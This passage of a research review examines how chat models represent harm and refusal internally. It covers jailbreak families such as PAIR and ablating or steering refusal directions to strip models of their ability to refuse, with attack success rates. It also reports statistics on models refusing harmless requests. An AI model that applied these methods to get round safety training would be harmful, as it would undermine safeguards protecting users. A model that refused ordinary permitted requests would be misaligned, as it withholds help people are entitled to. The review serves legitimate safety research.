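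The labels also leave out some of the words. The top four words for L14-C1 include "not" and part of the chatbot's name, neither of which is harmful subject matter. Pan and colleagues claim that L14-C6 activates when two cues occur together, but one prompt containing both cues cannot establish this. Showing it would require prompts with neither cue, with each cue alone and with both, and the projection would have to be large only when both are present.

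Pan and colleagues' results give some support for analyzing the directions separately. When they applied relevance propagation to the whole layer-14 activation, the top words mixed the harmful subject with the fictional frame. Applying it to individual directions separated the two better. It is unclear whether this would hold for a few hundred other prompts.

### How the directions develop across layers

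Pan and colleagues also measured relevance between directions in neighbouring layers. In the early layers, a direction typically received contributions from several directions in the layer before. In later layers, a direction received most of its relevance from the direction of the same rank in the layer before, as L20-C1 did from L19-C1. Prediction accuracy levelled off at layer 15, but the singular values of the main directions kept growing after that. Pan and colleagues interpret this growth as the model becoming more certain of its response.

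Some of this continuity would appear in any model. Layers only add to the residual stream, so most directions persist from one layer to the next, whether or not they relate to safety. A comparison with random directions would show how much continuity to expect by default. The mixing in early layers may also be less informative than it seems. The effective rank there was 1, so the secondary directions made up very little of the change, and small differences in the data could reorder or mix them.

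The growth of one direction could also come partly from the format of the training answers. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how the first word of a refusal affects a model's activations. Let w be the output vector of the target word, and let w̄ be the average of all output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns to them. The gradient of the training loss at the final activation is then

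g = w̄ − w

Training reduces the loss by moving activations against the gradient, towards w and away from w̄. If every refusal starts with the same word, every harmful example has the same w, and the changes tend to concentrate along one direction. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the matrix of first-word targets, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. It is 1 if all answers start with the same word and 2 if half start with one word and half with another.

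In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, more varied refusal openings were associated with higher stable ranks and made ablating a single refusal direction less effective. Pan and colleagues' supervised model was trained on two labels in equal numbers, so its targets were about as concentrated as the less varied refusal openings. The answer format alone could therefore produce a strong dominant direction in late layers. The format is a weaker explanation for layer 14, which is further from the output, and it explains little about which input cues the secondary directions respond to.

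### Removing the directions

Pan and colleagues tested the directions with three interventions:

- Removing the dominant direction L25-C1 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse.
- Removing L14-C6 eliminated refusal of jailbreaks from one family, called PAIR, and left refusal of the other jailbreaks intact. PAIR prompts typically combine an imagined scenario with a demand for an agreeable answer, which matches the interpretation of L14-C6.
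- Removing most of the secondary directions lowered refusal of harmful prompts, although the dominant direction was still in place. Pan and colleagues also kept every direction whose correlation with harmfulness exceeded 0.7, so that the model could still refuse plainly harmful requests.

The first result is surprisingly strong, because the decomposition covers only what the extra training changed, and some of the original chat model's refusals could have survived. Perhaps the extra training made existing refusals depend on L25-C1 too. Or the model may now have answered with labels, so that removing the direction that separated the two labels left it no way to express a refusal.

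To check for general damage, Pan and colleagues measured perplexity on the answers to ordinary instructions.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.10 |
| After supervised safety training | 6.59 |
| With L25-C1 removed | 7.04 |
| With L14-C6 removed | 7.32 |
| With most secondary directions removed | 7.23 |

All three interventions left the model about as good at predicting ordinary text as it was before the extra training. Oddly, removing L14-C6, which supposedly recognises one kind of jailbreak, raised perplexity the most, by 11%, compared with 7% for the dominant direction and 10% for most of the secondary directions together. L14-C6 probably has other uses in ordinary text, unless the interventions differed in strength. The formula for removing most of the secondary directions subtracts a multiple αᵢ of each direction vᵢ. This is ablation if αᵢ equals the activation's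 projection onto vᵢ, but if αᵢ is fixed, it is steering in reverse, which tends to do more damage.

The result for L14-C6 is the best evidence that a secondary direction has a specific role. General damage to the model would probably affect several kinds of jailbreak, but removing L14-C6 affected only PAIR, the kind its top words suggested. Since L14-C1 was untouched, the effect also shows that the model's refusal of PAIR prompts depended on more than their harmful subject matter.

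However, PAIR was also the standard jailbreak that the model found hardest to learn to refuse. With 10 training examples per jailbreak, 75% of PAIR prompts still got past the model, compared with 12% or less for three other methods. With 80 examples, 12% of PAIR prompts and at most 3% of the others did. Refusal of PAIR prompts may have been the most fragile, so that any moderate disturbance would have removed it first. Removing L14-C5 or a random direction of similar importance would help distinguish the two explanations. If PAIR refusals survived that removal and failed only when L14-C6 was removed, fragility would be an unlikely cause.

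### The missing random controls

Pan and colleagues report no random-direction control for their interventions. Such controls matter because *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Ablation is usually gentler than steering, but it can also have effects that aren't specific to the direction removed.

As a control, Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated random directions in Qwen 3 models. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change refusal rates in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ablating random directions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%. Pan and colleagues' model also has 8 billion parameters, so removing an arbitrary direction is less likely to have produced the L14-C6 result.

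Removing a few random directions is a weak control for removing most of the secondary directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, ten random orthogonal directions account on average for 10/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.24%. Directions chosen for their role in fine-tuning may account for far more. A fair control would remove the same number of directions and choose ones onto which activations have similarly large projections.

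*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) comes closer to that standard in a different refusal experiment. It took the difference between an activation that led to refusal and one that did not, and split it into a component along a chosen direction and an orthogonal remainder. Adding the component restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, while adding the remainder or matched random directions restored it in none. The sample is small, but the comparison shows that the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

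Winninger also tested secondary directions without the main one. These came from a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless requests, and were the directions along which its output changed fastest. Ablating the second to fifth directions but not the first suppressed refusal much less than an ablation that included the first. Adding the second direction to activations in the 8-billion-parameter model induced some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and adding the third or fourth had no clear effect.

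This contrasts with Pan and colleagues' finding that refusal falls even when the dominant direction stays in place, but the two results may be compatible. Winninger used plain harmful requests, for which the dominant direction may be enough, while Pan and colleagues trained and tested on jailbreaks. They also derived their secondary directions from the effects of fine-tuning, so those directions could include cues that comparing plain harmful and harmless requests would not reveal.

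### A shift away from the harmless prompts

Pan and colleagues explain the third intervention by arguing that secondary directions influence the dominant one, which controls refusal. Directions at the same layer are orthogonal, so any such influence must arise in later layers, which compute their output from the altered activation.

Removing the secondary directions moved the projections of harmful prompts on the dominant direction away from those of harmless prompts, past the usual values for harmful ones, yet refusal still fell. If the explanation is right, the projections should have moved towards those of harmless prompts. Jailbreaks reworded to avoid the cues that the model had learned did move that way, as expected. The paper attributes the lower refusal in both cases to an increase in the dominant projection, but the projection cannot have increased in both cases because it moved in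 opposite directions.

Perhaps later layers can use the dominant projection only within its normal range, so an extreme value fails to trigger refusal. The secondary directions may also affect the output without acting through the dominant direction. A third possibility is that the intervention disrupted the model's handling of long and unusual prompts. The perplexity check doesn't rule this out, because it used only ordinary instructions.

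One way to separate these explanations would be to remove the secondary directions, then reset the dominant projection to its value before the removal. If refusal returned, the shifted projection was the cause; otherwise, the secondary directions must matter in some other way. The existing intervention shows that removing many secondary directions affects both the dominant projection and refusal, but not that the change in the projection causes the change in refusal.

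### Did the model learn shortcuts?

Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to rely partly on features of known jailbreaks instead of the harm in the request. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Safety Mirage* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, describes the underlying problem as spurious correlations, or strong associations in the training data between safety labels and features that should not determine them.

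The training data makes this plausible. Only the harmful requests included jailbreaks, so every training prompt with a jailbreak's typical framing was unsafe. A model could reduce its errors by learning to recognise that framing, although it also had to recognise harmful requests written without it.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety guards, which are models that classify prompts and responses. In one training collection, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts carried the label "unharmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign that a response is safe. The most affected guard scored 37.7% on the paper's measure of sensitivity to such phrases, compared with 0.7% for a control.

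Pan and colleagues' main behavioural evidence is the pass rate of rewordings that avoided the learned cues. After 80 training examples per jailbreak, it was still 0.42, compared with at most 0.12 for the standard jailbreaks. After 160, it was 0.30, compared with at most 0.05. Training on familiar jailbreaks evidently didn't teach the model to recognise the same kinds of requests as reliably when they were worded differently.

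Shortcuts are one explanation for the gap. Another is that the rewordings were more varied than jailbreaks built on fixed patterns, which would make the rewordings harder to learn even for a model that responded only to harm. Rewording can also make a request less clearly harmful.

The pass rate is also a flawed measure because it can differ widely from the harmfulness score. Before the extra training, one jailbreak had a pass rate of 0.78 but a mean harmfulness score of zero, so a prompt could pass without producing anything harmful. Another had a pass rate of 0.02 and a harmfulness score of 0.33. For the rewordings, the supervised model's harmfulness score fell to 0.16 after 80 examples and 0.03 after 160. These scores suggest a much smaller remaining weakness than the pass rates do, although bare labels may have lowered the harmfulness scores too.

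The relevance scores only partly support the shortcut explanation. Role-play cues and demands for an agreeable opening contribute positively to the dominant direction, as expected if the model learned to treat them as signs of danger. Hypothetical framing contributes negatively, even though it also appeared in harmful training prompts. The model may have learned some of the cues in its training data and remained vulnerable to others.

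Using such a cue can also be reasonable, because someone who wraps a request in an imagined scenario and tells the model to open its reply agreeably has given some evidence of what they want. The cue becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it instead of the request's content. A model that does this should also flag harmless requests with the same framing, but Pan and colleagues' harmless test prompts had no such framing. Even on these, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 0.96 with 80 examples per jailbreak to 0.88 with 160, while the model trained with DPO stayed at 0.98. More training on jailbreaks thus made the supervised model refuse more harmless requests, but without framed harmless prompts, it is unclear whether jailbreak framing was the reason.

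## Separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing

Pan and colleagues' method detects what extra safety training changed, so it would miss a representation of harm that the model already had. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation directly in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). They found a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, and argue that it is distinct from the refusal direction.

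### Two token positions

A chat template places formatting tokens around a user's request. The tokens after the request mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Because an activation can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, the last token of the request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last template token, a few positions later.

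Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means at both positions:

harmfulness direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests), at the last token of the request

refusal direction = (mean activation on refused requests) − (mean activation on accepted requests), at the last template token

Both directions were derived mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, so in practice they differ mostly in where the activations come from. Further tests are needed to show that one direction concerns harm and the other refusal.

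The template tokens after the request seemed a likely place for refusal because models refused less without them. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The models still refused most harmful requests, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on these tokens. Some of the drop may also reflect an unfamiliar format, since chat models are trained with the template.

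### Harmful requests accepted, harmless ones refused

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the exceptions are more informative. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models accepted, many from the SORRY-Bench collection, and harmless requests from XSTest that the models refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to tell a user the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

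They then checked which group of ordinary prompts each mismatched prompt resembled. For an activation h, the score is

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests)

If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.2, so the prompt counts as closer to the refused harmful requests. If the score is negative, the prompt counts as closer to the accepted harmless ones.

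| Mismatched prompts | Closer at the last token of the request to | Closer at the last template token to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by the model's response at the last template token. The grouping by response appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

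The harmless prompts that the model refused are better evidence than the harmful requests it accepted. Zhao and colleagues selected the accepted harmful requests separately for each position, so the two positions may not involve the same prompts. A request apparently counted as accepted at its last token if the model complied when the later template tokens were missing. The model might refuse some of these requests under normal conditions, so finding them near other refused requests would be unsurprising.

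An analysis of Llama 2 partly avoids this problem by giving every prompt both a harmfulness score and a refusal score, each averaged over all layers. The harmless prompts that the model refused had negative harmfulness scores, while many of the harmful prompts it accepted had positive ones.

Fine-tuning gave mixed evidence that models recognise harm and refuse along separate directions. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models began accepting new harmful requests, yet the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed, which supports the separation. But at the last template token, these requests still differed from harmless ones along a direction that induced refusal when added to harmless prompts, so activations there don't depend only on whether the model will refuse.

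*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) may also conflict with the clustering result. It finds that, along the refusal direction at layer 11, the harmless prompts a model refused overlapped with those it answered. Zhao and colleagues' account predicts such an overlap at the last token of the request, but an overlap at the last template token would contradict it.

### Steering with each direction

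Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, causing refusals in 94% of cases, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, causing them in 100%. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal influences whether models refuse, but isn't always enough to make them refuse. The weaker effect could also reflect a difference in the strength of the interventions, because they added each difference between averages at its original length, and those lengths may differ.

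The two directions had a low average cosine similarity, about 0.1 in Llama 2. That is about six times the typical size for random directions, so the two are weakly related. Zhao and colleagues report that the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14. The similarity of 0.1 is low compared with 0.57, but the comparison is imperfect because 0.1 is the similarity between two directions, while 0.57 is between activations and a direction.

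### The reply-inversion test

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the direction made the model treat the request as more harmful or just made refusal phrases more likely. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities with a task in which the model should answer affirmatively if it recognises harm.

The prompt describes what a user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which sounds like a refusal. Adding a direction that makes the model judge the request as more harmful should change "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding one that only promotes refusal-like words should favour "No" whatever the request.

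In Qwen2, the results were as follows:

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it changes many answers to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No"; subtracting it tends to produce "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it produces "No" | Subtracting it does not produce "No" |

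The harmfulness direction made the model refuse ordinary requests and answer "Certainly" in this task. A direction that merely promoted either refusal or agreement would not do both, so this is the best evidence that the direction affects how the model assesses the request. The refusal direction behaved more like a preference for certain words. Adding it to harmless requests is a weak test, because the answer was already "No", but subtracting it moved answers towards "Certainly" even though the request was no more harmful.

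Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect when they restricted it to the earlier tokens. They also changed the wording of the question from model to model, since these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

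In a further experiment, they took directions from several neighbouring token positions and applied each to the tokens before the question. The direction from the last token of the request changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. That position may represent harm most clearly, but a direction may also work best on the kind of token it came from, which would put template directions at a disadvantage.

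*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but that result failed a stricter test that used random directions of the same length as a control. In that test, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed the model towards answering "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama 3.1.

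### One harmfulness direction or several

The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for each category in a labelled collection of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

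These differences affected the model's answers. On harmful requests from that category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in 32%, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so in 52%. Subtracting the direction for adult content also did so in 100%, so some categories seem to share a representation.

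A single harmfulness direction therefore averages partly different signals, as the refusal direction may too. The variation also fits a more modest interpretation, that activations at the end of a request mainly represent its subject, and that some subjects lead the model to judge the request harmful.

### Four directions once the reply begins

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis from the prompt to the reply, as groundwork for a training method against jailbreaks. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Together with the two from the prompt, this gives four directions per layer.

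In Llama 3.1 8B, the relationship between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends strongly on the layer. The cosine between the two prompt directions peaks around layer 12, where all four directions overlap, and falls in the late layers. By layer 27, each prompt direction still roughly aligns with its counterpart in the reply, but harmfulness and refusal directions taken from different positions are nearly orthogonal. An average over layers, like the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2, can hide such changes.

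The separation is less complete within the reply. The cosine between the two reply directions was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. Even 0.27 is about 17 times the typical size for random directions in this model.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt had cosines between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, with no peak like Llama's at layer 12. The two directions from the reply became more similar with depth, their cosine rising from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. At layer 27, the reply's harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.31 with the prompt's harmfulness direction, so it was closer to the reply's refusal direction.

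Chua and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, and conclude that the four-direction structure recurs in all five model families. They report that in every family the reply directions separate, and directions for the same concept stay positively aligned between prompt and reply. But the prompt directions separated to varying degrees, most clearly in Llama and Gemma.

Their choice of layer makes this agreement less surprising. For each model, they selected the layers with the highest value of

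(1 − |cos(prompt harm, prompt refusal)|) × (1 − |cos(reply harm, reply refusal)|) × |cos(prompt harm, reply harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, reply refusal)|

This score is high where the expected pattern is clear, so searching many layers and reporting the best one will tend to turn up the pattern, at least weakly, even in models where it is not a general feature. The results for Qwen are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The appendix describes the selected layers, 21 to 24, as similar to layer 27, where the cosine is 0.69, which is too high to show much separation.

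### What the reply directions measure

Let B, H and R be the average activations over benign answers, harmful answers and refusals. Chua and colleagues defined the reply directions, before scaling them to length 1, as

reply harmfulness = H − B

reply refusal = R − H

H appears in both formulas with opposite signs, which by itself pushes the cosine below zero. Suppose the three averages are unrelated, with B = (1, 0, 0), H = (0, 1, 0) and R = (0, 0, 1). The two differences are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is −0.5. This method would therefore likely give a negative cosine, rather than 0, for three unrelated kinds of text.

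The measured cosines were positive, so (H − B) · (R − H) > 0, which means that R has a larger projection onto H − B than H does. Refusals therefore scored higher on the reply's harmfulness direction than the harmful answers did. Since a refusal contains no harmful instructions, the direction can't simply measure how harmful the reply's text is.

The confusion probably comes from the prompt. Harmful answers and refusals both follow harmful requests, while benign answers follow benign ones, and attention carries information from the prompt into every token of the reply. Chua and colleagues interpret the direction as evidence that models recognise harmful content while producing it, but the direction may instead show that the model still represents the request as harmful. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same request would help distinguish these explanations.

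Because the models normally refuse harmful requests, Chua and colleagues obtained harmful answers by ablating the prompt's refusal direction during generation. They describe the ablation only as a way to obtain the text. If it was still active when they recorded the activations, H had no component along that direction, and the refusal direction R − H would resemble the prompt's refusal direction partly because of the ablation. Running the finished text through the unmodified model would avoid this problem, but the difference in wording between an apology and a set of instructions would still make their 32-token averages differ.

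### Position, template and wording

The tokens at the end of a request and at the end of the template have different functions, so directions taken from them could be nearly orthogonal even if harm and refusal were closely linked. This objection applies to every comparison between the two positions.

Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the template token where the decision forms vary along unusually few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates this number from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along orthogonal directions:

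participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. At the template token, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens of the request, it was more than 33 in the three models where both figures are available. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that near-orthogonality between the content of a request and the decision about it is "architecturally favored". If so, near-orthogonality would be weak evidence that training built two separate mechanisms.

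In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the similarity between harm and refusal directions varied with the token positions they were taken from. A harm direction from the prompt had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later position, but when Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the same prompt token, the cosine was 0.977. The 0.977 figure overstates the similarity, because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, which was bound to make them alike. Within the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller, the cosine was 0.49.

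A fairer comparison would hold the token position fixed and vary harm and refusal independently, using all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or accepted. The harmfulness direction would then come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts that got the same response, and the refusal direction from comparing refused and accepted prompts with the same level of harm. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that made one of these comparisons, between refused harmful and refused harmless prompts at the last template token. The difference did not reliably induce refusal, as expected if that position mainly represents the response, since both groups were refused.

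Wording is a bigger problem at the last token of the request than at the last token of the template, because only the request's last token varies between prompts. If the harmful requests in a collection usually end in an ordinary word and the harmless ones in a full stop, the difference between their average activations at that token will partly reflect punctuation.

Zhao and colleagues' clustering result is open to the same objection. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and so did some of the accepted harmless prompts in the comparison group. Similar phrasing could explain why the refused prompts clustered with the accepted ones at the last token of the request. It can't explain why the refused prompts moved to the other group at the last template token, but that move shows only that the second position reflects refusal, not that the first reflects harm.

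The reply-inversion result in Qwen2 is harder to attribute to punctuation, since there is no obvious reason why the presence or absence of a full stop would make the model reply that a harmless request could cause harm. A direction that mixes harm with wording could still have this effect if its harm component is strong enough.

### Other evidence for a split between detection and action

Several studies from 2026 looked for a division between detecting harm and acting on it. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a different extraction method on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the directions for recognising harm and for refusing were strongly opposed in early layers but close to the random baseline in deep ones. For attacks that unfold over several messages, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions from the last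 token of the instruction usually separated harmful from harmless cases better than directions from the template. It calls the two representations "partially distinct", which is more cautious than Zhao and colleagues' title.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) attributes recognising harm and refusing to different steps within each layer. The paper measured whether a linear classifier could detect harm from each step's output, and how much that output pushed the model towards refusal. Early attention steps made information about harm available, and MLP steps contributed the push towards refusal. Harm was already detectable in base models, while the chat versions had a stronger and more selective push towards refusal. This fits the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that harmful prompts can be distinguished from harmless ones in base models that do not refuse.

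A successful classifier is weak evidence on its own, however. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear classifiers on 48 prompts to recognise politically sensitive questions and got perfect accuracy in nine models. But classifiers that separated food from technology were also perfect, and so were ones trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of dimensions and few prompts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling. Accuracy on prompts left out of training was more informative, at about 50% for shuffled labels and 73–100% for real ones.

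Frank then ablated the direction for political sensitivity in four models. Three accurately answered questions they had previously censored, and the fourth often invented events. Those three models evidently contained the facts, and training had affected whether they used them. Frank describes the censorship as detecting a topic and then routing it to a learned response. Political censorship is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests, so this result supports the general idea that detection and response are separate more than it supports any specific claim about harm.

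To find out which information refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of activations between paired requests in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The swaps covered up to 16 directions associated with moral content. Swapping more directions increased the share of the full effect on the model's moral judgement that was reproduced, from 5% to 66%. For refusal, the share levelled off at 22–24%, while swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33%. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on information about harm but on little of the other moral information that affects the model's judgements.

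In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, a similar swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, so refusal and moral judgement drew on much the same information. Ablating OLMo's refusal direction eliminated its refusals but changed its moral-judgement score by only 0.02. In Llama 3.1, ablating the refusal direction lowered moral-judgement accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%.

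## How many directions are needed to control refusal

Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in 13 models by ablating one direction in each, yet later studies have found other directions that affect refusal. These findings seem to conflict partly because researchers treat three different questions as one: how many directions can each control refusal alone, how many a researcher must remove at once to stop refusal, and how many separate signals the model combines when it refuses.

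These numbers can differ. For example, a chain with five links depends on all five and can be cut at any of them, but one cut is enough to break it.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues studied how many directions can control refusal in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a direction as a refusal direction only if adding more of it made the model steadily more likely to refuse, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse while still behaving normally on harmless ones.

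The search started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, instead of averaging activations. It left the model's weights unchanged and favoured vectors that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and, when ablated, made it comply with harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

Ablating a single direction learned by this search suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 80.3% with the learned direction ablated and 79.7% with the difference-in-means direction, compared with 2.9% for the unmodified model.

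Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole sets of such directions. A refusal cone contains every mixture of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the b's are orthogonal vectors of length 1, called the basis. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The search tested both the basis vectors and random mixtures of them, with the aim that every direction in the cone should have both refusal properties.

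The weights must be non-negative because each basis vector points towards more refusal. Adding one vector while subtracting another would push the model both towards and away from refusal, and the effects could cancel. Negative weights can also make ablation ineffective. Suppose a harmful request raises an activation's projections onto b₁ and b₂ by 3 each. Ablating (b₁ + b₂)/√2 removes both increases. But the combined increase has zero projection onto (b₁ − b₂)/√2, so ablating that direction removes neither.

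Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models. They drew 256 directions from each cone, ablated each one on its own, and measured the attack success rate. As they added dimensions, the worst directions in the cone became much less effective.

The claim of five dimensions is less strict than it sounds, because Wollschläger and colleagues did not always find a basis in which every vector controlled refusal effectively. When they found none, they kept the basis whose mixtures worked best. Some directions in a large cone may therefore hardly suppress refusal, and the number of dimensions reported depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

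Within the Qwen2.5 family, performance fell faster in smaller models as the number of dimensions increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more orthogonal directions, since the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers per activation and the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 1,536. But a 1,536-dimensional space can hold far more than five orthogonal vectors, so something else must limit the smaller models, such as how their later layers respond to a change in the activation.

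For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues also drew several directions from a cone and kept whichever worked best on each harmful prompt. The success rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. The worst directions also became much less effective at five dimensions. They conclude that this model probably doesn't support a larger cone, although a different search might find one. They optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

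### A cone can surround a single direction

A five-dimensional cone doesn't show that the model uses five signals. Imagine a model that refuses whenever an activation's projection onto one direction, w, exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests push activations a distance m along w, and harmless ones don't. If another direction has a cosine of c with w, ablating it reduces the projection onto w from m to

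m(1 − c²)

A set of n orthogonal vectors can be arranged evenly around w, so that each has a cosine of 1/√n with w. These vectors form the basis of a cone centred on w.

| Dimensions of the cone | Cosine of each basis vector with w | Share of m removed by ablating one basis vector | Average cosine of a random mixture with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 0.87 |
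| 5 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.84 |

This hypothetical model uses only one direction, but it reproduces much of what Wollschläger and colleagues observed. The basis vectors, at the edges of the cone, are the least effective directions. They become less effective with each added dimension, while a typical mixture of them stays about as effective. Wollschläger and colleagues also noticed that the basis vectors tend to fail first.

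They also found that nearly all directions in large cones could still induce refusal when added, even where ablation had become unreliable. The imaginary model behaves the same way, because adding a fixed amount of a direction raises the projection onto w in proportion to c, whereas ablation lowers it in proportion to c². At the edge of a five-dimensional cone, addition has 45% of its full effect and ablation has 20%.

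One result looks more like evidence for several signals. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the best response worked better than ablating one direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly varied responses. With many attempts, the random variation mattered more than the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues infer that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. But the best direction to ablate could also vary between prompts if the model compared only one projection with a threshold, because harmful requests on different subjects may push activations in somewhat different directions.

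The percentages in the table show only that a large cone is compatible with a very simple mechanism. They are not predictions for real models, because those have many layers and ablation acts on all of them.

The two refusal properties make some other mechanisms less likely. If refusal required several signals at once, adding one direction to a harmless request should not cause refusal. If any one of several signals were enough, ablating one should not prevent refusal. A mechanism that adds up signals and compares the total with a threshold could produce both properties. The signals might still come from separate parts of the model, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions with representational independence, meaning that ablating one leaves the other's expression unchanged.

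### Counting the directions that must go together

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions a researcher has to use at the same time. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. If S(k) is the success rate with k directions and t is the steering dimensionality, they expect

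S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t

Using more directions should improve control over refusal, or at least not weaken it, until there are t of them, and should make little difference after that. Both conditions must hold for inducing refusal by adding the directions and for suppressing it by ablating them.

A response counts as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent. If ablation stops refusal in 45 of 50 responses but 15 of those are nonsense, the score is 30/50, or 60%. Without the coherence check, a method could score well by damaging the model so badly that it no longer produces a readable refusal.

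Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with one, two, three and five directions. For refusal triggered by safety training, they took the differences between activations on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They extracted directions from these differences in three ways:

- K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and uses the average of each. With one cluster, this is difference-in-means.
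- Singular value decomposition finds the orthogonal directions that account for most of the differences' total squared length.
- Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference.

The addition test used 50 harmless questions. The ablation test used 50 prompts in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. The models answered each prompt three times, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the responses.

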